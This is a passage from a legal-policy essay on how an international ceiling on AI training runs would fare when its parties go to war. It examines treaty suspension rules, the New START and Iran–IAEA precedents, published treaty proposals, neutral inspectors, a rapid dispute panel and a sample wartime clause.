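Suppose arbitrators hear the invented case seven years later, roughly as long as it took in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. They find that A was the aggressor and that it benefited from the suspension. A's notice then has no effect. The ceiling applied to A throughout, so A's run was a breach and A owes reparation.

The ceiling is probably easy to restore. It never stopped binding A, and B could suspend it only for as long as B's self-defence required. If the arbitrators had accepted a suspension based on the ordinary factors in Article 6, Article 13 would govern its resumption. Those factors no longer apply once the war is over, and one state can ask for the treaty to resume without the others' consent. According to the International Law Commission, the request may come from "one or several States Parties". In Caflisch's account, it comes from a party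 that took part in the war. The Commission's broader wording makes more sense, because Caflisch's would exclude C, the country with the strongest interest in asking.

Article 13 also lets states revive treaties by agreement. The Commission's example is the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, which gave each of the victorious Allied powers six months to tell Italy which earlier treaties it wished to revive. If A won the hypothetical war, it might offer to revive the ceiling on terms that let it keep its own new model but required B to give up its model. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that a state obtains by unlawful force is void, a rule that Khachatryan applies to the bargaining over the Strait of Hormuz. B could therefore disown such terms later, if it were still able to.

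All this assumes the war has ended. By late April 2026 the ceasefire between the United States and Iran had no end date, and in June the two presidents signed a memorandum. On 7 July, however, the United States declared the ceasefire over. A lawyer who had asked in May for a treaty to resume would have had to start again in July.

Resuming the ceiling limits future training runs, but it does not remove the model that A has already trained or, by itself, forbid A to use it. The arbitrators could order A to delete the model, and inspectors could watch technicians erase the known copies. But a trained model is a set of computer files, and no inspector can prove that A has not kept another copy. By then A may also have used the model to find software flaws, design weapons or train smaller models. Deletion would not undo any of that, and the engineers would still know what had worked.

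Sealing the model is somewhat better than deleting it. A would hand over a copy, destroy or lock up the rest, and agree that nobody could run the model without the consent of all three countries. A could still hide a copy, as it could with deletion, but inspectors could study how dangerous the sealed model was and compare it with the models A used later. A government may also accept sealing more readily, because it gives up the use of an expensive model without losing it for good.

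Either remedy leaves open what should happen to B's model. If B's suspension was lawful, the arbitrators have no obvious ground for taking the model away, and deleting only A's would leave B alone in the lead. That may be fair to B as the victim, but it would give A a strong reason to cheat, and C would still face a model above the ceiling. Sealing both models would protect C best, though B would have to agree, because it would be giving up a model it had lawfully made.

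A state that cannot restore the earlier position usually pays money instead. The arbitrators could value a destroyed airfield fairly well, but they would have much more trouble valuing a seven-year lead in AI. They could instead order A to hand over chips or accept a lower ceiling for some years, which would at least slow the development of its next models. These remedies all work better the earlier they come, and on Day 12, a week into the run, it would have been enough to stop the run.

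### Russia and the New START treaty

Two recent suspensions give some idea of how governments behave after giving notice. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. On 21 February 2023, a year into the invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. It had no clause on suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out.

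Russia did not rely on self-defence. In a statement reproduced by SeaWaves, its foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach, partly because restrictions had made it harder for Russia to inspect American sites. Russia also had an older complaint that it could not confirm that the United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Ukrainska Pravda (2023) reported that the ministry also claimed a "fundamental change in circumstances", which it blamed on American hostility and the escalation of the conflict in Ukraine.

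Article 18 leaves both grounds open even to an aggressor, but the second, a change of circumstances, was weak because Russia had itself caused the change by invading Ukraine. The US State Department (2025) called the suspension "legally invalid" and listed continuing violations, including Russia's refusal since 2022 to allow inspections or meetings of the treaty's commission. No court ruled on the dispute.

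The numerical limits largely survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would observe the limits. In June 2023 the United States responded with four countermeasures, including withholding its own data. APA's *US: Russia's suspension of New START invalid* (2023) reported that the United States gave Russia advance notice, said it could reverse the measures, and kept to the central limits. The State Department later told Congress that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for most of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it, according to *State Dept: Russia May Have Exceeded Warhead Limits*, but the department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded it by much.

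This is good evidence that a suspension does not have to start a race. In the model's terms, each government told the other that it would keep the limit, and each could check roughly whether the other did. Missile silos, bombers and submarines are large, and adding to them takes years. A government watching a rival's data centres would see less and have less time to react.

The case also shows that the benefit test could be awkward to apply. By suspending, Russia gained secrecy about its forces, but it lost American data in return and took little or no advantage of the freedom to deploy more warheads. A judge applying Article 15 would have to decide whether secrecy alone was enough of a benefit, and whether to subtract what Russia lost. Under the forward-looking test, the secrecy would probably count, since Russia could have expected it from the start.

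In February 2023 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia's decision to suspend New START "could be reversible" if Washington showed political will, according to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*. Russia never reversed it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day the ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) repeated the two grounds for suspension, material breach and changed security conditions. A right to resume a suspended treaty is of no use once the treaty has expired, and an AI agreement with a fixed term could also expire while suspended during a long war.

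Only informal restraints remained. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported that a Russian ambassador said in July that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing warheads but was ready to put stored capacity back into use. DeCamp (2026) reported that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, and that the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday". In November Putin, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), writing in Russian state media in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. That agreement doesn't appear to have restored any limit.

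### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran's case is closer to Article 14, because Israel and the United States had just bombed its nuclear sites, in June 2025. Iran's parliament then passed a bill suspending all cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The bill cited the violation of Iran's sovereignty and the danger to its "supreme interests", according to RFE/RL (2025). The president signed it on 2 July. Iranian officials maintained that the law suspended the inspection agreement but did not terminate it, as Kwong (2025) noted in *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*.

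The IAEA had already withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. It rejected the law, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, told Iran in August that Iran could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Grossi said in a speech the next month that a national law cannot create obligations for the agency (IAEA, 2025).

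Iran and the IAEA signed a practical arrangement in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and Iran declared it terminated on 20 November. Iran gave its fullest legal argument in February 2026, when it wrote that aggression and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). This is close to the language of Article 14, though Iran seems to have combined self-defence with an argument from impossibility.

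Article 14 could not have applied directly, because Iran's inspection agreement is with the IAEA and the Articles do not cover treaties between states and international organisations. The International Law Commission did accept that some of the rules might apply to such treaties by analogy. The same problem could easily arise with AI. If governments agreed a ceiling among themselves and each then signed an inspection agreement with a new international agency, the Articles would cover the agreement on the ceiling but not the inspection agreements.

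If a tribunal did apply Article 14 by analogy, Iran would have a fair case for secrecy about the sites its enemies had bombed and threatened to bomb again. Iran told the IAEA in the autumn of 2026 that it was worried about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. It would have a weak case for keeping inspectors out of its other sites. The June 2025 strikes left 13 of its 22 declared nuclear facilities unaffected, yet in the spring of 2026 inspectors could visit only the power station at Bushehr.

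Some restraint has survived here too. Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans it from making nuclear weapons. However, the treaty allows withdrawal at three months' notice, and Kwong thought Iran had a fairly straightforward case for leaving. Inspectors were at Bushehr again in September 2026. In November Iran refused to discuss wider monitoring while under threat of attack, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume it when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its foreign ministry said Iran would meet its duties under the treaty for as long as it remained a party (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026).

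Nobody outside Iran can confirm that it has. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and complained that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency last estimated the most enriched part at 440.9 kilograms.

Neither case shows what would happen if both sides in a war suspended the same limit. The United States and Russia were not fighting each other directly, and the IAEA was not at war with anyone. In both cases the state that suspended kept the main promise, or said it did, but stopped the inspections. An AI limit would work poorly without inspections. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. Inspectors who visited a data centre every month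 would catch a three-month training run before it finished. In the year and a half since the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium, a state could have completed six such runs, one after another.

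## What an AI agreement could say about war in advance

Under Article 4 of the 2011 text, any terms a treaty contains on wartime apply. Governments negotiating a ceiling on AI training runs could therefore decide in peacetime whether the ceiling continues during a war, which duties a state at war may drop, who inspects, and who rules on disputes. Their clause would have more force than the Articles because it would be part of a binding treaty, and it would hold even if a court found that the Articles do not reflect customary law.

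### How far a wartime clause reaches

The International Law Commission's text leaves much for a treaty's drafters to decide. Under Article 11, a state that suspends a treaty must normally suspend all of it "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so the parties could list the duties that a state may suspend separately. This would avoid a dispute over whether suspending the ceiling also suspends a register of chips. They could also replace Article 9's "reasonable time" for objections with a fixed number of days.

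Whether a wartime clause prevails over Article 14 is less certain. The commentary does not mention Article 4 among the rules that limit Article 14, so a government under attack could argue that it may suspend the treaty whatever the treaty provides. That argument is probably wrong, because self-defence does not override provisions designed for armed conflict, and a clause that keeps a ceiling in force during a war is one of these. But the commentary's examples all come from the law of war, and a ceiling that preserves a military balance is not part of that law. Drafters can remove the doubt by naming self-defence in the clause.

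A state can make that promise without giving up the right to defend itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have promised not to use chemical weapons even against an invader, but they may still fight the invader by any other lawful means. Article 51 does not exempt self-defence from limits that a state accepts in other treaties. According to the Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on state responsibility, an obligation restrains even a state acting in self-defence if the parties meant it as a definite constraint on states at war. The clause would therefore prevent a state from using self-defence either to justify suspending the agreement or to excuse breaching it. It would also weaken any plea of changed circumstances, because that plea covers only changes that the parties did not foresee.

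A court would probably refuse, however, to enforce a promise not to resist an attack at all, because it would leave a state defenceless. Even the narrower promise might fail if a state's survival were at stake, a case that the International Court of Justice left open in 1996.

Even an aggressor may rely on a treaty's own wartime terms, so drafters should also be careful about what those terms permit. If the treaty lets any party at war hide its chips, an invader may do so too.

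### Exit, war and force in the published proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording common in arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either hand over its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips or disable them permanently.

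The draft does not appear to mention suspension or a war between its parties. A government at war that wanted to train a larger model would lose the chips it needed if it withdrew. It would probably claim a right to suspend the ceiling instead, as Ukraine did with the landmine convention when the withdrawal clause prevented it from leaving.

The draft is much more explicit about force. It allows any party to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort. The acting state must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. States outside the agreement can be targets, including those that have withdrawn. The parties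 also agree that an action meeting these requirements is neither aggression nor a "justification for the use of force".

A state would give up far more under this promise than under a wartime ceiling. The ceiling would remove one means of defence, but a state that agrees that bombing its data centres does not justify force gives up the right to defend itself against that attack, and perhaps any claim under Article 14 as well. The promise might not hold, because the Charter's ban on force takes priority over other treaties and the Security Council could still call the strike aggression. The promise would be unworkable in a war between the United States and China. The agreement's executive council reviews whether a strike met the requirements, but it acts by consensus, so the state that carried out the strike could block a finding against itself.

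Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends an agreement that is easier to leave. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement setting a ceiling on training computation. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing the ceiling. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke includes this exit mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

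Finke's recommendation does not cover suspension or war. Under one of the older treaties in Finke's survey, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, withdrawal takes 12 months, and a party at war remains bound until the war ends.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes another approach in Plan A, a scenario that its *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. The United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and both help audit the data centres that hold the chips, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. If the deal breaks down, computing capacity built since it began is destroyed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's chips, or each could build its new data centres in a third country, where its rival could destroy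 them without killing anyone. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of the plan, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disagreements short of this destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that governments would have to "muddle through" case by case, which presumably includes wartime. The critic also feared that a country less dependent on AI chips than its rival might destroy both countries' chips to get ahead. That danger would be greatest in a war. An attacker holding a kill switch could, on the first morning of the war, turn off the chips that ran its victim's air defence, so the victim would have a very strong claim to disconnect the switch.

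### Keeping the ceiling in force

The simplest addition to any of these proposals would be a sentence keeping the ceiling in force during armed conflict, including conflict between the parties. Without one, the parties would have to use the factors in Article 6 to argue about whether the ceiling still applied. The sentence should mention suspension explicitly, which the landmine convention does not.

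An express promise to keep the ceiling in wartime might imply that everything else in the treaty lapses. The Commission left a presumption of continuity out of Article 3 partly because it feared such inferences. Drafters should therefore decide what happens to every duty, so rivals have to discuss a war between them in some detail before they sign. A government could still get around the clause by accusing its enemy of a secret training run and suspending the ceiling for material breach, the ground Russia used to suspend New START. Reliable inspection is the only good safeguard against this.

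The parties could also promise to confirm, within days of any outbreak of war, that the ceiling still applies. Article 12 would then bar any government that confirmed from suspending it under the ordinary rules. If a government refused, the others would at least have an early warning.

If a treaty restricts suspension but not withdrawal, a state at war can still withdraw. Delaying withdrawal until hostilities end would prevent this, and would stop a government from giving notice on the day it invades. But a nervous government may then leave while it is still at peace, as five of Russia's neighbours left the landmine convention. Long notice reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an attacker can give notice a year ahead and invade the day after it expires. A state could also abuse the delay to keep its rival inside the treaty, by provoking a border clash just before the rival's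 notice ran out.

The clause also needs a test for when hostilities have ended. In 2026 the United States described its attack on Iran as part of a conflict going back to 1979. On that view, neither country could have left such a treaty for decades. A fixed period without fighting, perhaps six months, would be easier to apply.

A complete ban on suspension would be too rigid, because some lesser duties, such as publishing where a state's chips are, could help an attacker choose its targets. The treaty could forbid any suspension of the ceiling but let a state at war stop publishing those locations. However, other states use the lesser duties to check compliance with the ceiling, and a government could hide its chips for safety and then use them for a forbidden run.

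Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. An agreement could therefore let a state at war scatter and hide its chips, provided it joined them only by slow connections. The chips could still run its air-defence software but would be nearly useless for a large training run. The state could get around this rule by installing faster cables, so someone would still have to check the connections in person.

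### Inspectors from neutral states

Inspectors from neutral states would be a compromise between admitting the enemy's officials and admitting nobody. Enemies have long used neutral intermediaries, and the International Law Commission quotes Gerald Fitzmaurice on wartime agreements made through a neutral state. A treaty could name the inspecting states in advance and train their staff in peacetime. The draft by Scher and colleagues currently requires inspection data to reach the enemy, and a treaty would have to prevent that too.

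In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, however, Friedman criticises Plan A for treating third countries as convenient locations when they have interests and leverage of their own. A neutral state could demand chips or security guarantees in return for its help with inspections. Many of the countries that know most about AI chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are American allies, so China would probably reject their inspectors.

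*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, one six months behind the other. In the model, an agreement is worth keeping only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. In Gan's illustrative example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes a voluntary agreement unsustainable from the start. Gan does not model a war, but inspection under bombardment could easily cost twice as much as in peacetime, and the model leaves out the risk of leaking secrets.

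A government that wanted inspectors gone could declare the site too dangerous instead of expelling them. The claim might be true, since the IAEA withdrew its own staff from Iran for their safety. Cameras and power meters could keep running for a while without the inspectors. The treaty could also ban large training runs at any site inspectors cannot reach, though only satellites and spies could then check compliance.

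### A panel that rules within days

In Gan's example, each side's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a side that cheats can catch up faster and its rival has less time to respond. The agreement stops being sustainable once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. The parties to the landmine convention took 20 weeks to answer Ukraine, which would use two thirds of those 6.89 months, while a ruling in ten days would use about a twentieth.

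A standing panel could rule that fast if the parties appointed it in peacetime and gave it a narrow question. It would assume that the state before it was defending itself, without deciding who started the war, and ask only whether that defence needed the measure that the treaty blocked. The draft by Scher and colleagues already allows only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. But its executive council begins with only the United States and China as members. A wartime panel would need to exclude the states at war and decide by majority.

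The draft also lets the head of its technical body change the computation limits immediately for 30 days when delay would create a security risk. A panel of neutral judges could use a similar power to allow one training run of a stated size if it thought a state really needed it, without suspending the ceiling for everyone. A government still could not exceed the ceiling on its own authority.

A government would have to show the panel where its defences were failing, and a leak of that information could be disastrous. The panel would also find it hard to refuse an aggressor, because if it never asks who attacked, an invader facing a counterattack may have as good a case as its victim. A government could also sabotage the panel before any war. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* presents the World Trade Organization's dispute system as a procedure that replaces brute bargaining, but that system's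 appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. Members of an AI panel should therefore stay in office until their successors arrive.

Even ten days may be too long. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if AI systems were already improving their successors very quickly, a violation that took several days to detect might be over before anyone could respond. A panel is much better suited to a training run that lasts for months.

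### Sealing disputed models

Arbitrators could order a state to seal its model after the war, but by then the state might have used it for years. A treaty could instead require the state to seal the model under neutral supervision as soon as training ended, and to keep it sealed until the dispute was settled. A government that expected to lose the use of a model would also have much less to gain from training it in the first weeks of a war.

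The duty mainly burdens an honest defender, which may have trained the model to stop an attack and would have to leave it unused. It should therefore apply immediately only to training runs that the panel had not approved. A state could use a model from an approved run during the war and seal it afterwards.

The easy way to cheat is to hide a copy of the model. Forethought points out that a government could copy a model's files out of a data centre just before a rival destroyed the data centre, so Plan A's kill switches would not solve this problem either. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body demand saved versions of a model during any declared run. Inspectors could later compare a new system with these versions to check whether it appeared to be derived from the sealed model, but they would have nothing to compare it with if the run had been secret.

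### Whether states would sign

Governments may refuse to sign a treaty that they cannot leave under attack. Kolb gave a similar warning about the landmine convention, and the nuclear treaties provide evidence for it. According to Finke, no nuclear-armed state has signed the nuclear ban treaty, which delays withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because, President Bush said, it "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people". Finke also argues that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

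The reply is that any exit open to one party is also open to its rival. If each government knows the other can drop the ceiling on the first day of a war, each has a reason to prepare a training run in peacetime, and the ceiling loses much of its value before anyone is attacked. Similarly, Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure could lead others to follow.

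The reply is stronger on the merits, but the objection may describe what governments will do. Every state, including the great powers, has joined the Geneva Conventions, which postpone any wartime withdrawal until peace. But those conventions mostly restrict how a state treats people in its power, not how strong it may become. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, is a closer comparison. It forbids the weapons "under any circumstances" but allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice. The great powers might therefore accept a ceiling that continues in wartime more readily than one they cannot leave. If negotiators had to choose between a wartime ceiling and a ban on withdrawal, they should choose the wartime ceiling and ask for a notice period much longer than a training run.

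### A sample clause and the three-party case

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no published proposal.

> The ceiling on training runs stays in force during any armed conflict. No party may suspend it because of the conflict, even in self-defence. No party may withdraw from this treaty until fighting has stopped for six months. A party at war may hide the location of its chips from the enemy and exclude enemy inspectors, but it must admit inspectors from the neutral states named in the annex. If it needs a larger run to meet a particular attack, it may ask the panel for approval, and it may begin the run only if the panel approves. The panel shall rule within ten days, without deciding who started the war. Models trained above the ceiling without approval shall be sealed at once, and those trained with approval shall be sealed when the war ends. Every party keeps the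 right to defend itself by all other lawful means.

In the hypothetical war between A and B, with C neutral, B and C receive A's notice of suspension on Day 3. Under this clause, the notice cannot release A from the ceiling, whoever attacked first, so C does not have to wait for the Security Council or choose a side. On Day 4, B asks the panel for permission to train one larger model, and the panel answers by Day 14. If the panel agrees, B's three-month training run ends around Day 104, nine days later than in the original case.

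A may then ask for the same permission, and a panel that cannot consider who started the war may have to grant it. C would again face two models above the ceiling, though inspectors would have watched both runs and the parties would have to seal both models after the war. The clause could let the panel refuse a state that the Security Council has named as the aggressor, but the Council would rarely do so in time.

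Suppose instead that A ignores the clause and begins its run on Day 5. If the neutral inspectors are in A's data centres, they should notice within days, and if A has shut them out, C knows that at once. B can then suspend the ceiling for material breach, because the clause rules out only suspension based on the war. Proving that A is training a forbidden model is much easier than proving that A started the war. But the clause does not stop A's run, and by the time it ends B and C may have lawfully begun their own.

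The clause would help most if A did not want a race and would begin a run only because it feared that B was about to. In the model of the two governments' choices, A kept the limit as long as it thought B more likely than not to do the same. A would still worry about a request to the panel, but neutral inspectors could report that B had not started, and A would have ten days to consider their report.
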